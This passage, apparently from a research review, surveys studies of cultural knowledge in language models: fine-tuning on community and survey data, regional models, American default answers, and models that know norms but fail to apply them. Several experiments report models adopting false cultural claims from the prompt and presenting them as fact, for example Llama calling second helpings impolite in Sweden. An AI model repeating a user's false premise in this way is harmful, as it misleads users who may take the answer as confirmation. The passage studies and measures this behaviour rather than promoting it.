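Neither experiment tested material that communities had written for the purpose. A program selected the cultural examples from a general dataset, part of which was machine-made. Sahu and colleagues call the fine-tuning results disappointing and suggest that creating or curating cultural data might be better than filtering it from a general dataset.

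### Learning from surveys

Earlier researchers had reported gains from training on curated collections. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, CultureBank, from 2024, as a set of cultural descriptions drawn from people's accounts online. CultureLLM, from the same year, used the World Values Survey, which asks people in about 120 countries about subjects such as family and religion. It combines 50 survey questions with one country's answers to make training examples, then generates variations on them.

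In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried the CultureLLM method on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 1,000 examples per culture and tested it in five languages, each with two tasks such as spotting hate speech or spam. The scores below are out of 100, and both missed cases and false alarms lower them.

| Language | Original model | With a cultural prompt, no training | After CultureLLM training |
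|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 56 | 50 |
| Bengali | 48 | 49 | 46 |
| Chinese | 30 | 28 | 32 |
| Spanish | 48 | 53 | 53 |
| Turkish | 44 | 57 | 59 |

Training helped in four of the five languages, but in Arabic, Spanish and Turkish a carefully written prompt helped about as much or more. The prompt was less reliable on questions about customs in five countries, which the researchers put to a different model. It lowered the score for four of the countries, while CultureLLM training raised the score for four.

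Some of the gains may have little to do with culture. The model's score for recognising Turkish spam rose from 38 to 51, though learning how Turks answer questions about family does not obviously help with that task. The answer is a single number in the survey examples and a 1 or a 0 in the spam test, so the model may have benefited from practice in giving short answers.

Training on several cultures at once can also cause interference, because an answer that is right in one country can be wrong in another. When Zhang and colleagues combined the original survey answers of all five cultures, the average score fell in four languages, though it rose in three when they combined the expanded examples instead. Their solution is to train a small add-on for each culture and have the model choose between them, which did best in most of their tests. But GPT-4o wrote its training examples from web searches,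 so the result doesn't show what a community's own material would add.

### Answers that native speakers rated

Guo and colleagues gave native speakers a larger role. Nine Chinese, Arab and Japanese annotators picked cultural questions out of existing datasets, rated answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10, and helped fill gaps in the datasets. There were few questions about social norms and everyday common sense, so native speakers studying abroad wrote 646 more. They got ideas by searching social media for posts about culture shock, in which people describe customs they had taken for granted until they left home.

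These questions cover things that people know but rarely write down. Native speakers could immediately answer 87% to 100% of the test questions about norms and common sense, depending on the culture. When the researchers searched Google for the same questions and scored the top ten pages, even the best page averaged 2.3 to 3.0 out of 10.

The researchers then trained four models to prefer the highest-rated answer to each question over the lowest-rated one. On new questions about Chinese culture, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10 and Gemma 2 9B from 6.5 to 6.9, but Mistral 7B only improved from 3.5 to 3.6. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference training can help. In most comparisons, their data worked better than general preference datasets up to 17 times as large.

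Training the models only to imitate good answers to the same questions worked much less well than training them on native speakers' comparisons of good and bad answers. With imitation, Gemma's Japanese score fell from 5.1 to 3.5, and Qwen 2.5 7B's Chinese score fell from 7.3 to 5.4.

GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings, so it seems to be a sound judge for these three languages.

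### Models built for one country

Several countries now have "regional" models, trained on local languages for local users. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones. No Indian model matched the average Indian's answers to questions about values as closely as the average American did, unless the researchers added special prompts.

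On one question, 53% of the Indians surveyed called military rule a somewhat or very good way to govern the country. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave a 98% probability to "very bad", the answer that 63% of Americans chose. This shows that training on Indian languages had not given the model typical Indian opinions. Such a gap between a model and public opinion is not always a failure, because a developer might have good reasons not to train a chatbot to favour military rule.

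Training on Indian material didn't reliably add knowledge either. Four of the models were adapted from global ones, so each could be compared with its original on 46 questions about Indian customs. Scores fell from 57% to 45% for Gajendra, from 57% to 52% for Airavata and from 81% to 79% for Sarvam-M, but rose from 50% to 53% for Aryabhatta. Agarwal and colleagues call all four changes statistically significant, but they asked each question 120 times, and repeating questions doesn't make the set more representative. Sarvam-M's loss is equivalent to about one question, while Gajendra's is equivalent to about six and is harder to dismiss.

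The researchers also had 115 Indians write short pieces about subjects such as their favourite festival, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or more exotic.

Japanese models give a more encouraging picture. The Swallow models are Llama, Gemma and Mistral models that have had further pretraining on Japanese text, followed by Japanese instructions. On Guo and colleagues' questions about Japanese culture, they scored much higher than the originals:

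| Model family | Original | After Japanese training | After also learning from native speakers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The Japanese training added 1.1 to 3.1 points, and the ratings added at most 0.4 more. This supports Sahu and colleagues' view that later training cannot easily make up for what a model missed earlier.

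The Japanese and Indian results are less contradictory than they look, partly because the tests were in different languages. The Japanese test was in Japanese, so a model could score higher just by understanding and writing the language better. The Indian questions were in English, which removes that advantage. The amount of training text may also matter. Agarwal and colleagues blame the Indian models' failures on a shortage of culturally grounded material, especially for pretraining. The shortage is far worse for many smaller communities.

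### Can a developer pick good material in advance?

Training a model on every available dataset to see which one works is expensive. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for dataset properties that a developer could measure beforehand. They took 9 to 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese and measured features such as vocabulary variety, repetition and how similar the examples were in meaning. They then combined these features into three summary scores for each language.

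Researchers fine-tuned three models on each dataset and found that some summary scores correlated with better results on cultural tests. But the scores that did so varied by language, model and test, and with so few datasets, some of these correlations could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then tested the scores by training separate models on a dataset's highest-ranking examples, its lowest-ranking examples, and a random selection of the same size. In Japanese, high-ranking examples on the first score beat the random selection in 8 of 15 comparisons and lost in one. In Arabic, high-ranking examples on the most promising score beat the random selection in 9 of 15 comparisons, but low-ranking ones did so in 8, so a developer couldn't use that score to decide which examples to choose.

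The same examples can help one model and harm another. One selection from CIDAR, a set of Arabic instructions, raised a DeepSeek model's test scores by 12% of the score range and lowered a Llama model's by 11%. Developers therefore can't assume that a dataset that helped one model will help another, and communities have no simple rule for writing examples that every model will learn from.

### When people supply the material and judge the result

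Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024), in *SCoFT*, had people from the cultures concerned both supply pictures for training an image model and judge the results. They recruited at least five people for each of five countries (China, South Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria), all of whom had lived in the country for at least five years. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned pictures, either from Google searches or from their own photographs, for a total of 150 to 200 per country. The pictures covered nine categories, such as food, clothing, religion and tools, and included both modern and traditional examples.

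The researchers used the new pictures to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, which had learned from a vast, largely unchecked collection of web images. A model fine-tuned on so few pictures can memorise and reproduce them on request. To prevent this, the researchers added several plainer captions to each picture's detailed one and penalised the model when the detailed caption produced a very different result from the plain ones. They also compared pictures by general features, such as the objects in them, instead of pixel by pixel.

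Their most unusual step was to use the original model's mistakes in training. For each photograph, they had the original model generate a picture with the same layout, then trained the new model to produce images more like the photograph and less like the generated picture. Because the layouts matched, most of the remaining difference was in how the original model depicted the culture.

Fifty-one people from the five countries then ranked pictures from the original generator and three fine-tuned versions, without knowing which was which. The original's average rank, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, was 3.07 for both cultural representation and offensiveness. The full method averaged 1.84 for representation and 1.78 for offensiveness. The simplest fine-tuned version was less offensive than the original in 63% of comparisons, and the later steps brought further improvement. People from every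 country ranked the original last, and only the Indian participants preferred another version to the full method.

The original generator scored highest on an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its description, so a developer who relied on that measure would have rejected the version that people preferred.

The experiment has some important limits. Rankings show which picture is better, not whether any of them is good, and the best of four could still offend. The generator is also several years old. The researchers set the aims and the categories, so the work was not community-led. Nor did they train a version on pictures that careful outsiders had chosen, so the gain may come from careful selection and not from who did the selecting. (The case for community control also has other grounds, such as a people's authority over its own heritage.)

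The evidence for text is less complete. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, native speakers supplied questions and ratings, but an AI judge scored the trained models. *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on Nigerian Pidgin for use in teaching. The researchers sent a survey to 50 native speakers. Eighteen replied, and they consistently found the answers understandable and suited to their context. This is encouraging, but people who liked the idea may have been more likely to reply.

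A more convincing experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on text written by members of a community and the other on an equal amount written by well-informed outsiders. Other members would then compare the answers without knowing which copy gave them. They would also need to check whether the training had made either copy worse at other things they use the model for, such as helping their children with mathematics.

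## Does a model that knows a norm act on it?

Models often fail to apply norms they can state correctly. A model may describe a custom accurately when a question names the country, but fail to apply it when someone asks for everyday advice, or drop it because the prompt contains a false claim. The models that wrote Indian stories also usually passed a quiz on facts they had got wrong in those stories. Researchers have looked for the cause in other experiments, sometimes by altering a model's internal workings while it answers.

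### Orange pumpkins in Japan

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. They call this the explicit–implicit localisation gap, meaning that a model does better when the prompt names the place than when only the language indicates it.

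Researchers tested seven models from 2024 on two versions of questions that had one American answer and one local answer, for example about common names. The explicit version was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The implicit version was in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali and named no country. Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the explicit version, and one small model, Aya 8B, scored 68 points higher on the questions about Bangladesh.

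The comparison changes both the language and whether a country is mentioned, so part of that 68-point gap may reflect poor Bengali. A question in French also doesn't show whether the user lives in Lyon or Dakar, though it does make an American answer less likely. But adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a city, greatly narrowed the gap. One word can't teach a model much about Turkey, so the model must already have had the knowledge.

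When the prompt named the country, the models' short stories became more alike, and an AI judge found them more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore tried to bring out local knowledge without naming the country. They recorded a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads, for prompts with and without the sentence about where the user lives. They averaged the difference and added it to the model's activity as it answered. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the share of local answers to questions about names from 61% to 74%, compared with 91% when the prompt named the country. An AI judge found the resulting stories less stereotyped than those written with the country in the prompt, but no readers from the countries concerned checked them.

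### From the user's country to the right unit

Customs vary from person to person, so it is hard to say that a model has given the wrong advice. Units of measurement mostly avoid this problem. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 conversations with imaginary users from ten countries. A user might mention buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac, then ask what temperature a picture shows. The model has to answer with a number and a unit, but is scored only on the unit.

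The researchers express what the model should do in a formula:

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

Here *y* is an answer, *X* is the conversation and *B* is a possible background of the user. The formula averages over possible backgrounds, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose a conversation suggests an 80% chance that the user is French and a 20% chance that the user is American. If Celsius suits 98% of French users and 5% of American ones, the probability that it suits this user is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 79%. A model that gives its most likely answer should choose Celsius, despite its uncertainty about the country. Mistaking a French user for a Brazilian wouldn't change that choice, because Brazilians use Celsius too. The right unit should therefore be easier to infer than the country, except for prices, where currencies differ.

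After one cue, the models named the user's country about 80% of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. After two cues, they almost always identified the country but still chose the right units less often. The gap narrowed when users stated where they came from, except for a Llama model that seemed unable to connect countries with units.

Without any cues, the models' guesses about the user were inconsistent. When asked for the user's country, most declined to guess, and the rest most often chose the United States. Yet the models gave prices in dollars but answered mainly in metric units, which Americans seldom use. Miao and colleagues conclude that models store the relevant facts without linking them.

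Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap, although smaller models still had a larger gap. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with no mention of culture, helped less. A developer could add the instruction about background to every conversation, but the model would then be guessing each user's nationality, often for questions where it makes no difference.

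Human annotators who had lived in the countries took the chatbot's role and chose the expected unit in just over 85% of conversations. They averaged a little over 75% on the conversations with American users that the researchers had mixed in as a check.

CAPRI also includes questions with no correct answer, such as whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening". Stating the user's country changed the answers of three large models in only 3% to 9% of these conversations. The experiment can't show whether the changes were improvements.

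### The country models assume

A model that doesn't use what it has inferred about a user falls back on a default. *The Culture Within* shows what that default is for social norms, using a benchmark called CultureLens. An AI model wrote the benchmark's 9,261 scenarios, which cover 75 countries, from the country profiles in the Cultural Atlas. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B, three models whose inner workings anyone can examine.

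When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced the difference to 7 to 9 points. The researchers also read 45 answers that conflicted with the norms of other countries, and found that these answers recommended the manners of an informal but punctual office, where colleagues use first names, fill silences in meetings and treat a 15-minute delay as unprofessional.

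The researchers then measured how much naming a country changed each model's internal state just before it began to answer. Of the 75 countries, naming the United States changed it least in all three models, so a model given no country was already close to its state for an American scenario. Country names that changed the state more also tended to improve the advice more.

All the prompts were in English, however, and a person who received an English question with no other context might also think first of an English-speaking country. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, removed this excuse by asking 44 questions, such as the legal drinking age, in 11 other languages without naming a place. They tested 32 models. American answers appeared in 50% of the replies, whereas coincidence would account for 26%. (Indonesia, for instance, has the same drinking age as the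 United States.)

Many of these American answers did little harm. Most commonly, in 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. A Korean who asked for "my" international dialling code got both +82 for Korea and +1 for the United States. In 6.5% of replies, the American answer replaced the local one. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution.

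Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the American bias worse. It led models to list more possible answers, and the extra answer was often American. It also reduced a separate bias towards the more populous of the countries that share a language. Spanish answers still tended to fit Mexico or Spain better than Honduras or Bolivia, so even a model without the American bias could give a Honduran the wrong answer.

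### Choosing the right behaviour and recommending it

In one CultureLens scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the Cultural Atlas, people there do not open gifts immediately. CultureLens first tested whether each model would choose to set the gift aside or open it right away. In a separate test, the model wrote its own advice, which two AI judges compared with the documented norm.

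The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the right option and the share in which it wrote suitable advice.

| What the prompt added | Llama: chose / wrote | Gemma: chose / wrote | Qwen: chose / wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% / 44% | 78% / 40% | 76% / 52% |
| The country | 76% / 58% | 84% / 63% | 87% / 75% |
| The true norm | 86% / 76% | 98% / 77% | 95% / 82% |
| The country and the true norm | 93% / 93% | 98% / 93% | 98% / 96% |
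| The country and a false norm | 36% / 18% | 29% / 16% | 44% / 43% |

When only the country was named, the models chose the right behaviour in 76% to 87% of multiple-choice scenarios but recommended it in 58% to 75% when giving advice. *The Culture Within* concludes that multiple-choice tests overstate how well models behave. They do, but guessing may explain much of the difference. If a model has a 50% chance of guessing right whenever it doesn't know the answer, scores of 76%, 84% and 87% mean that it knows about 51%, 67% and 75% of the norms. Those figures are close to how often the models gave suitable advice. The correction is rough because models don't guess at random, but it makes the gap weak evidence that they know norms they don't act on.

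The judges were also strict about omissions. Gemma's suggestions for someone in Hungary with a free weekend were thermal baths, a long walk and coffee. They left out family, although the documented norm is that free time revolves around it. The advice wasn't wrong for Hungary, and a tourist might have preferred it. Of the 60 partly suitable answers that the researchers read, 36 gave accurate advice but left out the behaviour in question.

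Adding a value to the prompt, meaning a sentence about what matters to people in the situation, gives better evidence that models have knowledge they don't use. With such a sentence, Gemma put visiting family first in the Hungarian weekend scenario. Across all the scenarios that had a value, including it raised the share of suitable advice by 8 to 13 percentage points compared with giving only the country. The value might have given the answer away in some cases, because the AI model wrote it from the norm, but the gain was still 7 to 11 points where the two shared no important word. The models seem to have learned the customs but not which one to mention in a given situation.

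Taboos are a harder test, because the user may be about to cause offence without knowing it. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. In China, for example, a green hat suggests that a man's wife is unfaithful. In some questions, the researchers asked directly whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. In others, they hid the taboo in a harmless-looking request, like one for help choosing a green hat for a colleague in Beijing.

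GPT-4o-mini recognised 95% of the taboos when asked in English. For 68% of all the taboos, it recognised the taboo but still went along with the hidden version. The 95% figure is probably too high, because the model answered only 76% of the individual questions about the taboos correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71% of the direct questions correctly but gave an offensive answer to 87% of the hidden ones.

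The models broke taboos more often when the culture was close to the language of the question, which does not fit a simple default to American or English norms. Models may answer more cautiously when the question is about a distant culture than when it is about a familiar one.

### A false statement about Indonesia

The last row of the CultureLens table comes from an experiment that can separate missing knowledge from knowledge the model has but doesn't use. It had four steps:

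1. The model reads that the party takes place in Indonesia and gives its advice.
2. The researchers add a false sentence, "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving", and ask again.
3. The judges compare the new advice with the documented norm, without seeing the false sentence.
4. The researchers run the model once more and prevent it from drawing on the false sentence as it writes.

The false norms reduced suitable advice to between 16% and 43%, lower than when the prompt named no country. In the two-option test, the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were actively choosing the false norm.

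For the fourth step, the researchers used 400 scenarios and blocked the model's attention to the false norm. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words. On scenarios that Llama had answered correctly when given only the country, it gave suitable advice 26% of the time after reading the false norm, and 89% of the time when attention to the norm was blocked. For Gemma, the figure rose from 18% to 86%. Qwen's design ruled out this method, so the researchers overwrote its internal record of the false sentence, and the figure rose from 53% to 93%. Both methods helped much less, or not at all, on scenarios that the models had originally got wrong.

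The false statement therefore overrode the models' knowledge without removing it. This was predictable, because reading a sentence doesn't change what a model learned in training, and blocking the sentence is almost the same as deleting it. The location of the override is more informative. A model processes text in a series of layers, and blocking the norm in only four of Llama's 32 layers, or six of Gemma's 48, recovered most of the effect. The models processed true norms at the same depth. They appeared to use whatever norm the prompt stated, with little checking against what they had learned about the country.

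Following a false norm in the prompt is sometimes appropriate. A novelist, for example, may want advice about an imaginary Indonesia where people open presents immediately. Qwen often treated the false norm as a fictional premise of this kind. One of its answers about Egypt described the usual custom and explained that the prompt had overridden it. Llama was more likely to repeat the false norm as fact. Given only the country, it correctly answered that people in Sweden may politely decline a second helping. Given the false norm as well, it answered that declining is impolite in Sweden. To a user who had heard a rumour, such an answer would look like confirmation.

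How the prompt presented the false norm mattered a great deal. The table shows how often each model still gave suitable advice.

| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| As a plain statement after the country | 18% | 15% | 48% |
| As something the user had heard | 31% | 45% | 86% |
| As a plain statement before the country | 39% | 44% | 81% |
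| With the user's doubt added | 43% | 60% | 91% |

Qwen's advantage disappeared once the norm came with a source. This matters for retrieval because retrieved passages come with an apparent source. If a community has written and checked the passages, deference is useful, because the model will follow the community's account even where its own default differs. But the same deference would lead the model to repeat the mistakes in an old travel guide. Developers who use retrieval therefore have to check the documents themselves.

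### Training a model to object

The researchers then tried to correct the problem by fine-tuning the models on scenarios from 67 countries, leaving out eight others for testing. One version learned from good answers to prompts that named only the country. Another also learned from prompts that stated a value, a true norm or a false norm, with example answers that corrected the false norms. The table shows how often the models gave suitable advice for the eight test countries.

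| Model and training | Country only | With a true norm | With a false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 60% | 92% | 17% |
| Llama, good answers | 67% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama, with corrections | 68% | 86% | 86% |
| Gemma, no extra training | 63% | 94% | 16% |
| Gemma, good answers | 71% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemma, with corrections | 70% | 87% | 88% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 74% | 95% | 47% |
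| Qwen, good answers | 77% | 100% | 18% |
| Qwen, with corrections | 74% | 89% | 93% |

Training on good answers alone made the models more likely to accept false norms. When the models were given a false norm, adding corrections to the training raised the share of suitable advice to between 85% and 93% across familiar and new countries. But it also made them 5 to 7 points worse at following true norms. Their advice improved only modestly when they were given just the country, which fits the limited gains from other kinds of cultural fine-tuning.

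After training, the models gave suitable advice more often when they had read a false norm than when they had read no norm (86% against 68% for Llama). A false norm is a strong hint because it identifies the behaviour that matters, and the right answer is the opposite of the stated norm. The results for new countries therefore may not show that the models learned to compare a claim with their knowledge.

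A further test on Llama, which removed the country from the prompts, raises a more serious doubt. The trained Llama still gave suitable advice in 80% of scenarios, both after false norms and after true ones. Without a country, "Gifts are opened immediately" is neither true nor false. Llama must have learned something about which norms the dataset treats as correct, perhaps from their wording or because many Cultural Atlas profiles emphasise similar things, such as respect for elders.

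The version that learned only from good answers shows the same pattern. Before training, naming the country improved Llama's advice by about 16 points. After training, it added only about 4, because the advice given without a country had improved so much. Llama had partly replaced its English-speaking default with an average of the countries in the Cultural Atlas. This is progress if most users live in countries that resemble the average, but it doesn't amount to learning how people behave in a particular country, such as Indonesia.

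When He and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model only on requests with hidden taboos, its rate of offensive answers fell from 68% to 22%, but its accuracy on direct questions also fell, from 76% to 69%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the model overreacting to sensitive words. They then added questions about people's values from an international survey. Training on this mixture raised the share of taboos that the model both recognised and respected from 29% to 75% in English.

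### When the exception is real

CultureLens treats the Cultural Atlas as the truth about each country, but a profile of Indonesia can't describe every family in a country of more than 280 million people. Someone who tells a chatbot "We open presents straight away" may be reporting a real custom. A model trained to correct false norms could tell them they are wrong about their own community.

*The Culture Within* acknowledges the danger and tests something close to it by turning false norms into personal requests. For example, a host might ask a guest to keep their shoes on, although visitors there usually take them off. A considerate guest would do as the host asks. The three models recommended following such requests in 75% to 84% of cases before training with corrections, but in only 21% to 36% afterward.

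Adding 4,491 examples of requests to Llama's training repaired the damage. The new version honoured every test request and also mentioned the usual custom in 99% of cases. When the prompt named a country, it still gave suitable advice after about 83% of false norms. However, the test requests were similar in form to those in the training, and all were sincere.

The host in the example is also making a request, so nobody has to decide whether what they want is typical. A woman from Sulawesi who describes how her village receives gifts is making a factual claim that contradicts the profile, just as the false norms do. The researchers did not test such claims, but their method would probably count correcting her as a success, because the judges compare every answer with the country's profile.

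Untrained models already have a milder form of this problem. When the prompt stated a true norm that differed from the model's default but didn't name the country, the models followed it in only 61% to 67% of scenarios outside the English-speaking countries. When the prompt stated that people point with their chin, a Samoan norm, Gemma called it a trick question. Qwen called a Saudi gesture for "come here" incorrect or even rude in many cultures, but agreed with the prompt once it named Saudi Arabia.

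*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests models with people who differ within a culture. It uses 60 fictional people, ten from each of six cultures, including Afghan, Māori and Nepali. Each person accepts some of their culture's values and rejects others, chosen at random. These values determine which norms the person wants to follow, such as deferring to elders. Models read 18 earlier conversations with the person, which show these preferences only indirectly, and then answer questions about health.

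GPT-5.2 accommodated people's wishes to follow a norm 6.5% of the time and their wishes to avoid one 52% of the time. The 52% overstates how well the model responded to people's wishes, because it scored 47% without reading the conversations. For example, an answer that never mentions elders will suit someone who doesn't want them involved. When the researchers explicitly listed each person's preferences, GPT-5.2 still accommodated only 22% of the wishes to follow a norm.

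These percentages probably overstate the failure. GPT-5.2 both wrote the checklists and scored the answers, and it agreed with two human annotators on only 64% and 62% of a sample. A checklist could also require advice about a rash to address several family customs, which few patients would expect. The test is still more realistic than a country profile in one respect, because a model can fail it by assuming that every Afghan wants the same thing.

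### Do newer models do better?

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and the experiments on models' internals used systems that are small by current standards. The health test included GPT-5.2, and Mor-Lan and colleagues tested several other leading models from around the same time, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Grok 4 had the strongest American bias of all 32 models. Its replies in other languages contained American answers 42 percentage points more often than chance would explain.

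The researchers also repeated the questions with the country named. More capable models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones were American answers, which means that American answers did not decline as quickly as other mistakes. A model that makes ten mistakes, six of them American answers, is still better for a Mexican user than one that makes fifty, ten of them American.

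Step-by-step reasoning, which many newer models do before answering, helps some tasks more than others. It nearly solved the problem of choosing units once the instructions mentioned the user's background. In the health conversations, an instruction to look for cultural cues raised the rate at which GPT-5.2 accommodated the norms people wanted from 6.5% to only 10%. Choosing Celsius takes one inference from a country to a unit, while advising a patient who wants to involve the family requires noticing that wish and fitting it into the medical advice.

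A developer could check a new model by asking for the same advice in four ways: with the country named, with only a hint of the country, with a false claim about it, and with a true exception from a member of the community. A reference such as the Cultural Atlas is enough to write the first three, but the fourth requires people who can say where the reference does not apply to them.

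## Which parts of a culture can be put into data?

Data can record facts about a culture and many of the patterns in how its members behave, but it can't capture membership. Some knowledge should stay out of datasets because its keepers restrict who may hear it. Scholars disagree most about whether data can capture the knowledge that people act on but have never put into words.

Teaching a system a culture could mean any of three things:

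- **Knowing facts about it.** In the Philippines, younger people traditionally greet an elder by taking the elder's hand and pressing the back of it to their own forehead. Filipinos call this *mano*, and a model can learn that much from a sentence.
- **Behaving as its members expect.** A model would also have to advise a visitor well about when to offer the gesture, or write a family scene that Filipino readers found believable.
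- **Taking part in it, answerable to others.** A grandson who walks past his grandmother without greeting her may hear about it from his mother. He can apologise or argue that the custom is old-fashioned, and the family may treat him differently afterwards.

Models often fail to apply cultural norms that they can state correctly, so having the facts does not guarantee appropriate behaviour. Appropriate behaviour also does not make anyone answerable for it. ChatGPT could write a flawless Welcome to Country, but it could not welcome people itself because it has no Country.

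### More than people can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually can't explain how. In *Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi extends this point to ordinary eyesight. When he moves his hand in front of his eyes, its colour, shape and size would seem to keep changing if he did not take into account many other clues, including some from his eye muscles and inner ear.

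A skill that nobody can explain may still leave enough traces in data for a model to learn from. Programs learn to recognise faces from photographs, for example, without a list of rules. Polanyi's point concerns what people can tell, so it limits what an interviewer can record. If a grandmother can't say how she knows that a greeting was grudging, the interviewer can't write it down, but a dataset can contain things that nobody has told anyone.

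The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent 45 years studying physicists, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge sound more mysterious than it is. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds:

- **Relational tacit knowledge** is what people could explain but haven't, perhaps because it is secret or because they don't realise that the listener needs it.
- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is in the body. Chicago Reference gives the example of balancing on a bicycle.
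- **Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a society. Cycling through traffic requires it, because the cyclist has to know what other people on the road expect.

Collins first noticed relational knowledge among scientists who were building a new kind of laser. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how those who worked only from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy component on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the component upside down above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential. Once physicists understood why the wire had to be short, anyone could write the requirement down.

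Much of what community evaluators contribute is relational in this sense. Mozambicans take off their hats in hospital, which was never a secret, and this went into data as soon as someone asked. Collins thinks people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit too. His one exception is collective knowledge, and even there he says only that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee".

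The three kinds usually occur together. A machine can do most of a master baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. Collins and Thorne make a similar distinction between a salute and a greeting. Anyone can salute again by repeating the movement, but a greeting has to change with the situation, and the same gesture in the wrong place can seem hostile, mad, foreign or like a joke.

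The Understanding Society blog post *Tacit knowledge* (2009) suggests that what a person knows at a formal dinner may be more like a rough map than a sum of beliefs. If so, a survey that collects beliefs one at a time will miss how they fit together, and a long recording of the dinner might preserve more.

### Reading is not an upbringing

Collins has applied his argument to language models. In his account, people acquire collective knowledge by living in groups, beginning with the family, where a child learns to speak, to tell clean from dirty and to behave properly. The family is small and consistent, so the child's world is stable and a rattle is always called a rattle. A language model begins with written text, which children learn only later, and is trained on text from every group at once, including liars and cranks. Developers correct its behaviour afterwards, through ratings.

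In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and who learns about the world only from the internet. Collins argues that this child, though fully conscious, would form no stable picture of the world, so a lack of consciousness isn't what stops an AI from forming one.

There is a good reply in Collins's own research. He holds that "language contains practice", meaning that someone who talks with a group for long enough can learn to judge as its members do without doing what they do. He never worked as a gravitational-wave physicist, but he twice passed a test that required him to answer questions as convincingly as one. If conversation can replace so much practice, a model trained on enough of a community's conversation might also acquire much of that community's judgement.

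Collins also concedes that neural networks find their own rules and could keep up as a society changes, whereas older programs could only follow the rules programmers wrote. His remaining objection is largely about which conversations models learn from, since important knowledge passes through speech in small, trusting groups and most of it never reaches the web.

This limit comes partly from what developers have collected, and recordings such as Te Hiku's interviews with elders reduce it. But the ideal training material for family manners would be years of recorded family life, which few families would agree to provide. Collins also thinks the order of exposure matters. A child hears a few people first and the wider society later, and a collection of recordings does not reproduce that sequence.

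Collins and Thorne illustrate the point with a fringe physics paper. It looked professional, but the physicists who received it decided not to pursue it. Some had never heard of the journal or the author, and others recognised the author as a familiar kind of crank. Like the Hawaiian teachers who ask who taught a storyteller, they relied on their knowledge of the people in their field.

In April 2025, the two researchers also tested chatbots and people on a variation of the Monty Hall problem. In the original puzzle, one of three boxes hides a car and the others hide goats. A contestant picks a box, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 chatbots advised switching. The ten people who gave usable answers all considered that a survivor might prefer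 the goat.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because several of the 20 chatbots were versions of the same model. Collins and Thorne also expect later models to solve the puzzle once people have discussed it online, and they would attribute that success to the discussion. A later success would therefore be inconclusive unless someone also tested the models on a new puzzle.

Collins and Thorne also make the broader claim that models fail on questions nobody has written about. This has not held up in mathematics, where models have since solved problems whose answers nobody had written down. Collins and Thorne do accept that machines could contribute to research where everyone agrees on the procedures. Greetings are a harder case because people keep changing what counts as a good one.

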